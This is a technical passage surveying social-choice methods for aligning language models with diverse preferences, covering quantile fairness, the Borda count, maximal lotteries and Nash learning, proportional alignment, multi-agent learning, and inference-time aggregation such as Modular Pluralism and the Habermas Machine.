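At α = 1, people approve only policies that are ideal for them. With n people, it is then NP-hard even to find a policy that gets roughly 1/√n of the largest possible number of approvals. The proof treats people as points in a network and links two of them whenever they want different actions in some situation. A policy can be ideal for a whole group only if no two members are linked, and finding the largest such group is known to be hard. For moderately sized tasks, Alamdari and colleagues use mixed-integer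 programming with one yes-or-no variable per person.

The volumetric Borda count maximises the sum of everyone's quantiles. Nobody's quantile can exceed 1, so a q-quantile fair policy always achieves at least a fraction q of the highest possible score. But a policy that maximises the score can still give someone a low quantile. In the three-community example, the policy chosen by the Borda count never answers C and leaves community 2 with a quantile of 0.02. This policy is outside the proportional veto core, although in other settings the Borda count has a reputation for finding broadly acceptable compromises.

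How hard it is to maximise the Borda score in general is an open question. One shortcut is to consider only policies that give each person at least the most common return among random policies. Within this set, any local maximum of the score is also the highest, but a policy outside the set may score higher. In the three-community example, the shortcut gives 0.47 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.10 for C. This policy scores 0.578, just below the true maximum of 0.581, but community 2's quantile is 0.19, compared with 0.02 at the true maximum.

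### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated inspection task. Each of five warehouses is normal, risky or in the middle of an incident, which makes 243 possible situations. At each step an inspector can visit one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or do nothing. Unvisited warehouses may deteriorate. Each person loses reward when an incident occurs at a warehouse they care about. The researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor, between 0.25 and 5 when there were five people and between 0.25 and 10 when there were ten.

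They estimated each person's quantiles from 500,000 random policies. The results below are averages over ten versions of the task, with each person's returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same return. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, and higher is better.

| Rule | Gini, five people with one warehouse each | Nash welfare, same people | Gini, ten people with random warehouses | Nash welfare, same people |
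|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total return | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Highest minimum return | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Maximum quantile fairness | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Maximising total return did badly with five people because it almost ignored one of them. Maximum quantile fairness had the lowest inequality in both settings, although its Nash welfare with ten people was slightly lower than under the approval and Borda rules. The Borda policies came from the shortcut, which guarantees everyone a reasonable return, so the experiment may make the Borda count look fairer than it is.

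A low Gini index isn't enough to recommend a policy. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Welfarist Control Design* in which two people bear costs of 1 and 2 under one option and 3 each under another. The second option has a lower Gini index, although it is worse for both people. This isn't a serious problem here, because the quantile rule never selects a policy if everyone would prefer the same alternative, and a policy that is worse for everyone would have lower Nash welfare.

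The more important weakness is the choice of rules for comparison. The experiment gave each person's rewards an arbitrary scale but judged the results on rescaled returns, so rules that added or compared the raw rewards were bound to do badly. A fairer test would include rules that rescale everyone's rewards before taking the sum or the minimum, since these are scale-invariant too. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) takes that simpler approach. It represents each person's priorities as a vector of weights, scales every vector to the same Euclidean length, and averages them.

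There are several reasonable ways to rescale, and they can give different results. Suppose one person puts weights of 1 and 0 on two criteria and another puts weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on them. Both lists have a geometric length of 1, and their average favours the first criterion by 2 to 1. If each list must instead add up to 1, the average favours it by 2.5 to 1. Using volume avoids this choice but requires deciding how to measure the set of policies.

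### Whether duplicates change the result

Suppose the developer lists two wordings of C and every community regards them as equivalent. The triangle becomes a four-cornered solid, and a random policy now answers with some version of C half the time on average, up from a third. Communities 1 and 3 dislike C, so a random policy becomes worse for them, and any given mixture of A, B and C rises in their rankings but falls in community 2's. Maximum quantile fairness now gives A and B about 0.25 each and the two versions of C 0.51 in total, up from 0.31, although nobody's preferences have changed.

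The rule is therefore scale-invariant but not independent of clones. Halpern and colleagues observe that the number of versions of an answer in a sample is often arbitrary, and reflects how the developer generated and filtered the responses as much as what people prefer. The problem would be worse if the developer counted every possible text, because there are far more ways to word a long answer than a short one.

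The developer could restore the original result by drawing random policies from a distribution in which the two versions split C's original weight. Like other fixes for the Borda count, this requires the developer to recognise duplicates.

### Scaling up to language models

The warehouse task has 1,458 pairs of situation and action, and sampling the random policies took up to two hours per version on 20 parallel processes. Alamdari and colleagues say the method will need better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, situations and actions. A language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary has about 10^470 possible 100-token responses.

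Faster computers wouldn't solve the whole problem. Almost all of those responses are gibberish, so a guarantee of doing at least as well as 37% of random policies is worth very little. The estimated quantiles would also stop distinguishing good policies from mediocre ones. With 10,000 possible responses to a prompt, the returns of policies drawn uniformly at random vary only about 1% as much as the rewards of individual responses. A policy that is slightly better than average for everyone would therefore usually beat all 500,000 sampled policies for every person, and its estimated quantiles would all be 1.

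Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, combine people's preferences over text without using volumes. They treat each partial text as a situation and each next token as an action, and they measure how much a person likes a statement by the probability that the person's own model gives it. They then find the distribution over complete statements that maximises Nash welfare and convert it into next-token probabilities, much as one recovers a policy from an occupancy measure. The result satisfies a different proportional guarantee: no group with, say, 30% of the people could take 30% of the probability, assign it to statements of its own choosing, and leave at least one of its members better off and none worse off. Multiplying one person's scores by a constant does not change the result. However, the method has to list every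 possible statement, and the paper tested this guarantee on only 81 statements, formed from three tokens at each of four steps.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses sampling instead of volume to choose one statement that a divided group can accept. The method draws statements from a language model, then repeatedly picks a person at random and removes whichever remaining statement that person likes least. The last statement left is very likely to be in an approximate version of the proportional veto core. The number of statements required depends on the accuracy the developer wants, but not on the size of the population.

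Their formula requires almost 11,000 statements to guarantee a margin of error of 0.1 with 95% confidence. Far fewer were enough in a simulation where GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with different backgrounds and wrote 100 statements on each topic. Chooi and colleagues used samples of 20 people and 20 statements, and measured how much leeway the winning statement needed before no group could block it. On abortion, the average leeway was 0.0008 for a veto-based rule, 0.0075 for the Borda count and 0.087 for choosing the statement most often ranked first. A randomly chosen statement needed 0.061. The simulated people may be more predictable than real ones, but the voting rules ranked in the same order on data from real elections and surveys.

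Sampling from a language model also solves the problem of gibberish, because the model rarely writes any. But it makes the choice of model politically important. If a model writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time, any group that dislikes the insult and makes up more than 1% of the population can block it. If the model insults the minority half the time, the group would need to be more than half the population. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that people must broadly accept the source of the statements.

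Choosing one statement is also a different problem from choosing a policy. If the only options are A, B and C, counted equally, the veto core in the three-community example contains only B. Community 1 can block C and community 2 can block A, but no community ranks B last. When mixtures are allowed, community 2 can also block B, because it prefers even a small chance of C to B.

### Learning the reward functions

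The remaining obstacle is obtaining a reward function for each person. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) learn these functions for simulated driving and robot tasks without knowing who made each comparison. Their method converts each recorded run of behaviour into a list of numbers and finds the main directions in which preferred runs differ from rejected ones. A new user's answers to a few questions then determine how much weight each direction gets.

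Kalra and colleagues use these rewards to train a separate policy for each user, but a developer could combine them instead. Volumetric rules would suit this because they don't need the rewards to share a common scale. The rules would still be sensitive to errors in the relative sizes of a person's rewards. Kalra and colleagues also warn that a reward function can predict comparisons well and still produce the wrong behaviour.

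Using a single polytope also requires everyone to discount the future at the same rate. A patient person gives later visits more weight than an impatient one does, so their returns depend on different occupancy measures. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies how to maximise total welfare in that case. The difference hardly matters for a chatbot whose users judge each answer as a whole, but it could matter for an agent that manages someone's savings.

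## The case for choosing a policy directly from pairwise preferences

The policy-stage rules above start from a reward function for each person, which a developer rarely has. Some researchers propose skipping rewards and choosing the policy directly from people's pairwise comparisons. Their main argument is that a reward model has to rank the responses, and majority preferences don't always form a ranking.

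Suppose that three people rank three answers to the same question:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Bob | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

Ann and Cara prefer answer A to B, Ann and Bob prefer B to C, and Bob and Cara prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a Condorcet cycle. No reward function can reproduce it, because the reward for A would have to be higher than itself. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts a 50% split for every pair, but the real split is 67 to 33.

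Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses as input and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because it compares the responses directly, it can represent cyclic preferences and depends less on the pool of training responses than a reward model does.

The two approaches can disagree even when people's preferences contain no cycle and the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose that the KL penalty allows only two policies. One always writes a response with a reward of 1. The other writes a response with a reward of 10 a quarter of the time and one with a reward of 0 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average reward, 2.5 against 1, but people would prefer the first policy's response in about 55% of comparisons.

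Someone who trusts reward sizes can reply that cycles come from counting how many people prefer one option to another. If the developer knows how strongly Ann, Bob and Cara feel, adding up their rewards always gives a ranking, possibly with ties. The argument for using comparisons directly therefore appeals mostly to people who doubt that anyone can measure how strongly people feel.

### Computing a maximal lottery

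When majorities form a cycle, any single answer loses to another. A maximal lottery avoids this by randomising. Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one such lottery exists.

In the example of Ann, Bob and Cara, the lottery gives answers A, B and C with probabilities p(A), p(B) and p(C). Each majority wins by two thirds to one third, a margin of 1/3. Against a rival that always answers A, the lottery wins when it answers C and loses when it answers B, so its average margin is (p(C) − p(B))/3. Similarly, its average margin is (p(A) − p(C))/3 against a rival that always answers B, and (p(B) − p(A))/3 against one that always answers C. None of these margins can be negative, so all three probabilities must be 1/3. Every other rival is a mixture of these three, so the lottery doesn't lose on average to any of them either.

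In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Among the 23 voters in Conitzer and colleagues' example, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7, so A gets a probability of 3/11, B gets 7/11 and C, the Borda winner, gets only 1/11.

### Nash learning as a game

Munos and colleagues turn this idea into a training method, Nash learning from human feedback. Two players each choose a policy. Both policies respond to the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the chance that a random person prefers their policy's response. The developer looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player gains by switching alone. Because the game is symmetric, both players can use the same policy in equilibrium, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. Halpern and colleagues explain that, for a single prompt without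 a KL penalty, this policy is a maximal lottery.

A linear program can find the equilibrium when the list of responses is short, but a language model has too many possible responses for that and has to approach the equilibrium by self-play. The model writes one response, an opponent writes another, and the preference model's comparison of the two is used as the reward for an ordinary training step. In many algorithms of this kind, only the average of all past policies converges, so the developer would have to store many copies of a very large model. Munos and colleagues avoid this by using a geometric mixture of the current and initial policies as the opponent. They prove that the latest policy then converges without averaging, in the idealised case where training can set each response's probability separately.

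They also argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better than a reward model does. In their example, one type of person always prefers the second of three responses to the first, another prefers the first to the third, and another prefers the third to the second. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three responses probabilities of 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. A policy that maximises a fitted reward gives the first response every time. If the shares change to 34%, 33% and 33%, that policy switches entirely to the second response, while the equilibrium hardly changes.

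This stability depends on the cycle. Kim and colleagues point out that with two responses and a 51–49 split, Nash learning without a penalty always gives the majority's response, just as reward maximisation does. A shift of two percentage points reverses the answer. Nash learning spreads probability across responses when majorities conflict, but it still ignores a minority that consistently loses.

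### What the KL penalty changes

In practice developers add a KL penalty for each player. The equilibrium policy then satisfies

policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(win(y)/β) / Z

where win(y) is the chance that response y beats a response drawn from the policy itself. The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so training has to find one that is consistent with itself. Exactly one such policy exists.

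When there are only two responses and a share P of the population prefers the first, Nash learning multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving that response by exp((P − ½)/β). With the earlier 60–40 split, a reference policy that writes both responses equally often, and β = 0.1, Nash learning gives the majority's response 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the reward-based method. Because win rates can't exceed 1, even a unanimous preference raises a response only from 50% to 62% when β is 1. A developer therefore can't reuse a value of β from reward-based training and expect similar behaviour.

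The three-community example has a Condorcet winner, B, but only by narrow majorities, and the penalised equilibrium approaches it slowly:

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| No penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Vojnović bounds the gap between the penalised policy and a true maximal lottery. No rival can beat the penalised policy with probability above ½ + β × log(1/m), where m is the reference policy's probability for its least likely response. For three equally likely responses and β = 0.1, the limit is 61%. If the least likely response has a probability of one in a million, the limit is below 100% only when β is below about 0.036. Language models give most possible texts far lower probabilities than that, so the bound is more useful for short lists of candidate responses.

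### Which properties maximal lotteries have

Maximal lotteries satisfy Condorcet consistency, which means that if one answer beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, they always choose it. A lottery that sometimes gave another answer would lose to one that always gave this winner. Maximal lotteries also satisfy unanimity, and Halpern and colleagues report that no rule using only anonymous Bradley–Terry comparisons loses less welfare in the worst case.

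Adding an exact clone of an option doesn't change the result. If someone adds a copy of A to Ann, Bob and Cara's list, the two copies split A's probability of 1/3, and B and C keep theirs. This still holds with the KL penalty as long as the copies also split A's probability under the reference policy.

*Population consistency* means that if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, the combined population should choose it too. Maximal lotteries have this property because each margin in the combined population is a weighted average of the two groups' margins, so a lottery with no negative margin in either group can't have one in the combined population. According to a 2016 theorem by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, which Vojnović cites, maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies both population consistency and a stronger version of independence of clones.

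Maximal lotteries do not satisfy *monotonicity*, the requirement that extra support for a response never lowers its probability. If A's win over B in the 23-voter example grew from 12–11 to 13–10, with the other majorities unchanged, A's probability would fall from 3/11 to 3/13. This happens because the larger margin raises the probability of C, which beats A. Kim and colleagues note that the Borda count satisfies monotonicity.

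Near-duplicates are another weakness. Halpern and colleagues report that adding one can change the lottery, however close it is to the original. Suppose A beats B by 50.1% to 49.9%, so the lottery always picks A. A slight rewording of A is then added, which beats A by 50.1% to 49.9% but loses to B by the same margin. The three responses now form a cycle with equal margins, and B's probability jumps from 0 to 1/3. When the majority for A over B is large, a close enough rewording can't give B any probability. It can still take all of A's probability if slightly more than half of people prefer the new wording, but this does little harm because the two answers have the same content.

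A penalty makes these jumps smaller. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) use a penalised version of the same game to compare AI agents. They prove that a small change in preferences moves the equilibrium by at most a proportional amount, and that this limit rises as the penalty weakens. The developer gains stability but has to accept a policy further from a maximal lottery.

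### Proportional alignment as a rival aim

Kim and colleagues want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first, a goal they call population-proportional alignment. They reject the aim of beating every rival policy. Their minimum requirement is weak, because the ratio of a response's probability to its share of first choices only has to stay above some positive number, which can depend on the population.

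Even this conflicts with Condorcet consistency when there are only two responses. In the earlier 60–40 split, a Condorcet-consistent rule never gives B, so the ratio for B is 0.

Supporters of maximal lotteries can add that always answering A wins 54% of comparisons against a policy that answers A 60% of the time. Supporters of proportionality can reply that winning comparisons is the wrong test when a system answers the same question millions of times, since the minority could get some of the answers without getting all of them. Dividing the answers this way seems reasonable for matters of taste, but it is much less attractive when 10% of people believe in a dangerous medical treatment.

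Pairwise data also can't reveal the first choices that exact proportionality requires. Kim and colleagues compare two populations:

- In one, a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, A, C, and the rest C, A, B.
- In the other, two thirds rank them A, B, C and one third C, B, A.

In both populations, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each with two thirds of the vote. A proportional policy would give each response a third of the probability in the first population, but A two thirds and B nothing in the second. A method that uses only these percentages can't produce both results. The developer would have to ask people for their favourites, and could then pick a person at random for each answer and use that person's favourite.

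Without that information, Kim and colleagues use a response's lowest vote share in any head-to-head comparison as an upper limit on its share of first choices. This works because everyone who ranks a response first votes for it in every comparison. Their policy picks each response with probability proportional to its limit.

Suppose that members of the three communities always choose according to their rankings. A's worst pairwise result is then 40%, against B. B's is 60%, against A, and C's is 35%, against either. The policy divides each of these by their sum, 135%, to give A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.44 and 0.26. B gets more than its 25% share of first choices because so many people rank it second. A and C each get about 74% of what exact proportionality would give them.

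An adjustable sharpness s moves the policy towards majority rule:

probability of y is proportional to u(y) × exp(s × u(y))

where u(y) is the worst result. At s = 0 this is the policy above. At s = 10, B's probability rises to 0.88, and as s grows without limit the method always picks the response with the best worst result. A Condorcet winner always has the best one, because its worst result is above 50% and every other response loses to it.

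Kim and colleagues tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured the policy's win rate, which is how often people preferred its choice to a random film, and its proportionality score, which is the smallest ratio of any film's probability to its share of first choices. As sharpness increased, the win rate rose from 60% to 78% and the proportionality score fell from 0.49 to 0. Reward maximisation had a win rate of 78% and Nash learning had one of 77%, and both had a proportionality score of 0.

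The results for a language model with three billion parameters were less clear. In one task, the model chose a favourite colour from ten on behalf of 1,000 simulated people. In the others, two simulated groups, making up 80% and 20% of the population, disagreed about either the level of expertise or the friendliness of a response.

| Task | Win rate, s = 0 | Score, s = 0 | Win rate, s = 1 | Score, s = 1 | Win rate, DPO | Score, DPO |
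|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.0003 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Friendliness | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.38 |

When two groups each have a clear favourite, the formula should give exact proportionality at s = 0, a score of 1, but the trained models reached only 0.14 and 0.50. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to noise from GPT-4.1, which classified the responses, but training may also have contributed. On expertise, the method did barely better than DPO, which isn't designed to be proportional.

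### When models learn from one another

The methods so far need someone to pool the comparisons. Vojnović (November 2026) studies several agents that don't pool them, such as models at institutions that can't share data. Each agent trains on its own preferences while observing the others' policies. In every round, an agent improves its responses subject to a KL penalty with its own β.

What the agents collectively do depends on the reference policy, which the penalty discourages an agent from leaving, and the *challenger*, the standard against which the agent judges its responses. Each can stay fixed or be an average of the policies that the agent observes. The reference average is geometric because separate penalties for departing from each neighbour's policy have the same effect as a penalty for departing from the geometric average of those policies. The challenger average is arithmetic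 because competing with each neighbour in turn is equivalent to competing with the arithmetic average of their policies.

The earlier example of three agents is one instance of this model. A central agent gives responses X, Y and Z rewards of 6, 0 and 0.3. Two outer agents give them 0, 1 and 0.5. Each outer agent puts 20% of its attention on the centre and the rest on its own policy, while the centre puts 30% on each outer agent. All three have the same β. The four combinations give these results:

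| Reference | Challenger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Each agent trains alone, and they disagree |
| Fixed | Averaged | The agents influence one another but settle on different policies |
| Averaged | Fixed | All three end up writing X |
| Averaged | Averaged | All three end up writing Y |

An agent's *influence* is its long-run share of the network's attention. To calculate it, imagine someone who keeps moving from the current agent to one that it observes, with probabilities equal to the attention weights. This person spends a quarter of the time at the centre and three eighths at each outer agent. When the reference is averaged, each agent's weight in the collective decision is

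weight = influence / β

With a fixed challenger, these weights apply to the rewards, and the centre's strong preference for X wins, as before. With an averaged challenger, they apply to the agents' comparison probabilities. Y then beats X 55% of the time and Z 57% of the time, so Y is the Condorcet winner and the outer agents' mild preference prevails.

Dividing by β gives more weight to an agent that trains more aggressively, with a smaller β. If the centre's β were more than twice the others', its weight would fall enough for Y to win in the fixed-challenger case as well. A badly trained or dishonest agent with a lot of influence can therefore distort the result far out of proportion to its share of the membership.

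X's victory also depends on the fixed standard used to score responses. The calculation uses reward scores, which can be any size. If the agents instead scored their responses by how often they beat a fixed challenger, an equal mixture of X, Y and Z, every score would lie between 0 and 1, and Y would win by 0.54 to 0.49. So a fixed challenger lets strong preferences dominate only if the agents score responses with something like a reward model.

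When both the reference and the challenger are averaged, Vojnović's general guarantee is that the agents' combined policy, averaged over all rounds, is approximately a maximal lottery. The guarantee doesn't cover the policy of any particular agent or round. If the weighted majorities form a cycle, the agents may keep changing their policies, so a developer who stops training and releases one of the models could get something far from the lottery. With a fixed reference and an averaged challenger, the agents can settle on different policies. Any weighted average of those policies is approximately a maximal lottery for the corresponding weights, but the approximation gets worse as the agents disagree more, and the process doesn't select one set of weights as the collective choice.

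Vojnović tested the averaged reference with a fixed challenger on three copies of a small language model. Each copy learned to favour a different quality that people had rated in HelpSteer2, a dataset with two responses to each prompt. The central model had the largest weight in both versions of the experiment, in one because of its low β and in the other because it received the most attention. The response with the higher weighted sum of ratings differed from the one with the higher plain sum on 220 of 400 prompts in one version and 234 in the other. After 25 rounds, the combined policy favoured the response with the higher weighted sum on 94% and 93% of those prompts, respectively.

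This is good evidence that the weights still matter when training is only approximate. But each model's preference was a rated quality, so the experiment didn't involve communities with conflicting values. It measured only the relative probabilities of the two rated responses, and a model that favours one of them might write something else when answering freely. It also provides no evidence about maximal lotteries, because the challenger was fixed and two responses can't form a cycle.

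## The case for combining outputs at inference

A developer who combines preferences in the data, the reward or the policy has to choose a rule for combining them before anyone asks a question. If the developer instead keeps a separate model for each community and combines the models' answers when a question arrives, the rule can depend on the question. A system might give nurses extra weight on drug doses, show several views on abortion, and pick a writing style at random. The developer can also change the rule without retraining the models, or add a model for a community they had overlooked. But someone still has to decide which rule suits which question, and that decision may affect the answer more than the rule itself does.

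### Ways to combine answers

In the three-community example, the same three models can produce almost any result:

| How the system combines the outputs | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Vote, counting first choices | A |
| Vote, by Borda count or pairwise majorities | B |
| Vote, adding predicted ratings | C |
| Random draw of one community's model | A 33%, B 26% or C 41% of the time |
| Each community's favourite, side by side | A, B and C |
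| Another model merges the answers | A new text |

Conitzer and colleagues propose a simulated vote, in which a model predicts how a panel of people would rate the candidate responses. The panel can change with each prompt to represent the people that question affects. The voters could even be ethical principles, each with a model that rates responses by that principle alone.

A random draw is simpler, because one community's model, picked in proportion to population share, writes the whole answer.

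Showing several answers avoids choosing a winner, but a small set still has to leave some views out. *Habermolt* (2026) credits Fish and colleagues with methods for selecting a set of statements that is guaranteed to represent people's free-form opinions proportionally. Showing several answers suits a chatbot better than a robot, which can follow only one route at a time.

### Merging answers with Modular Pluralism

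Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, pair a large language model with several small community models. They made six of these by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each community model comments on the user's question, and the large model uses the comments in one of three ways:

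- To cover a range of views, it summarises all the comments in one answer.
- To reflect a particular viewpoint, it selects the comment that fits best and bases its answer on that.
- To match a population, it produces separate answer probabilities after reading each comment, and the system averages them by population share.

The large model needs no retraining, so the method also works with commercial models whose weights are secret.

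One test measured how many of the values relevant to a situation appeared in the answer. Coverage was 27.8% higher than with the strongest alternative for Llama 2 13B, and 50.3% higher for ChatGPT. In another test, the models predicted the most common survey answer in various American demographic groups. Accuracy rose from 45.6% to 50.8% with Llama and from 53.1% to 56.4% with ChatGPT. The gains were largest for political parties, which is unsurprising because the community models were trained on political media.

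Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, objects that Modular Pluralism assumes each community model represents its community well, which is hard to test. For example, left-leaning articles may not reflect the views of left-leaning people as a survey would. Jo instead trained one small Llama model directly on the distribution of Americans' survey answers. On new questions, its average distance from the real distribution was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the untrained model. But when Jo trained the model to match people's answers to game-show questions, it lost some of its creative ability. Modular Pluralism avoids the risk of such side effects because it leaves the large model unchanged.

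Developers may not need separate models to cover several perspectives in one response. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained single models to do this, and they outperformed a version of Modular Pluralism in which a newer model with 14 billion parameters wrote the summaries. The stronger argument for separate community models is therefore that a developer can add, remove or reweight them later.

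### Choosing a group statement with the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is a Google DeepMind system that writes statements for a group to endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it mostly on groups of about five people in the United Kingdom. It works as follows:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
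2. A language model writes many candidate group statements based on these opinions.
3. A personalised reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule that is independent of clones combines the predicted rankings and selects a statement.

In the experiments, the participants themselves then ranked a set of the machine's statements and wrote critiques of the winner. The machine used the critiques to produce revised statements, and participants voted again. They preferred the revised winner to the original winner between 64% and 68% of the time.

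To compare the machine with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups a mediator and offered them a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a skilled mediator.

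Tessler and colleagues used numerical representations of the opinions and statements to estimate how much the majority and the minority each contributed to the statements. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority in 20% to 26%.

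Chooi and colleagues point out that the minority's influence is an average across the experiments and doesn't guarantee anything to a particular group, so they looked for a voting rule that does. The result may also not hold for much larger groups. Tessler and colleagues suggest that newer models could take in a thousand opinions at once. But *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested models on summarising 1,000 opinions about tariffs and found that they represented minority views less well than other views. It attributes this to how few minority opinions there were.

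Some critics reject consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that a developer could prompt the system to highlight disagreement instead.

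Participants in these experiments checked the predicted rankings by voting themselves. A chatbot that answers millions of questions would also lose this important safeguard, because it has to rely on predictions alone. Running the simulation many times helps only if the errors are independent. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) gives a bound for that ideal case, under which the majority of 100 runs is wrong less than 0.04% of the time if each run misjudges a voter 30% of the time. If the model mispredicts rural voters' choices in the same way on every run, more runs won't correct the error.

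### Learning an ensemble without knowing the communities

The methods above need information about which communities exist or what individual people think. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs neither. It learns a weighted set of reward functions, called an ensemble, from comparisons that don't record who made them. The developer trains one policy for each reward function and keeps the policies separate until someone asks a question.

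Their condition is *pairwise calibration*. If 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, the reward functions that agree with them should have 70% of the total weight. The error of an ensemble is

average over prompts and pairs of (weight preferring y to z − share of people preferring y to z)²

and the ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if this is at most ε.

An ensemble of about 1/(4ε) reward functions is enough to keep the mean squared error to ε. Suppose the developer could copy the reward functions of k randomly chosen people and weight them equally. If a share p of the population prefers y to z, the share among the k people has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). The expected squared error is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one group of k people has an error no larger than that. With 25 reward functions, the typical error is at most ten percentage points,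 whether the population is a thousand or a billion.

The proof doesn't give a practical method, because nobody can observe people's complete reward functions. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for one prompt with known percentages. Halpern and colleagues instead fit one reward model to the recorded vote shares, fit another to the remaining errors, readjust the weights and repeat.

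Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models in this way on each of four datasets, three with human annotators and one with model-generated scores. Two to four reward models were enough to match the vote shares on new prompts better than any single reward function that counts each pair as a win for one side, and the improvement levelled off at about six. However, that baseline is easy to beat. If people split 63 to 37, a reward function that picks the majority's response has a squared error of 0.37², or about 0.14, but a single Bradley–Terry model that predicts 63% has no error. The ensemble's advantage should appear after policy training, because a policy optimised for a single reward function tends to produce only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues did not train policies, but they had the reward models rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings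 differed.

The advantage is clearest in the earlier case where 60% of people preferred A and 40% preferred B. With β = 0.1, a single reward model led to A 98% of the time. A calibrated ensemble gives 40% of its weight to reward functions that score B higher. If the system draws a policy according to these weights, and each policy nearly always produces the output its reward function scores higher, users see B about 40% of the time. Optimising harder makes each policy's output more consistent, but doesn't change how often the system draws that policy.

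As Kim and colleagues' two populations showed, pairwise percentages don't reveal first choices, so with more than two responses pairwise calibration no longer ensures that each favourite appears in proportion. Suppose that the members of the three communities always choose according to their rankings. Then 40% of people prefer A to B, 65% prefer A to C and 65% prefer B to C. Two very different ensembles match these figures exactly:

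| Ranking | Weight in the true ensemble | Weight in another calibrated ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | 5% |
| B, A, C | 25% | 60% |
| C, B, A | 35% | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 35% |

If each policy outputs its top-ranked response, users see A 40% of the time with the true ensemble but 5% of the time with the other ensemble. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### What votes and random draws guarantee

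A voting rule's properties hold only over the candidates that the system generates. Suppose the pretrained model writes the plain-language answer C only 1% of the time. If it generates ten candidates, C is missing about 90% of the time, and with 100 candidates it is still missing more than a third of the time. A rule that satisfies unanimity can therefore return an answer that everyone likes less than one the model didn't write. The developer can reduce this problem by having every community's model contribute candidates.

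A random draw is proportional over many uses, but each user sees only one result. In the three-community example, the system returns C 41% of the time, although 65% of people rank it last. A member of community 2, who can barely understand A or B, gets one of them 59% of the time. Before the draw, the developer could exclude responses that most people reject, but here that would exclude C and leave community 2 with nothing it can use.

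Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove extreme reward functions from an ensemble at a limited cost in calibration. The theorem is weak when people disagree a lot. A reward function counts as extreme only if it disagrees with annotators at a rate above a threshold, which is at least twice the lowest possible rate plus 3√ε. In one of the four datasets, the average majority was 63%, so the lowest possible rate is about 37%. With ε = 0.01, the threshold is at least 104%, which no reward function can exceed.

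### When the same minority keeps losing

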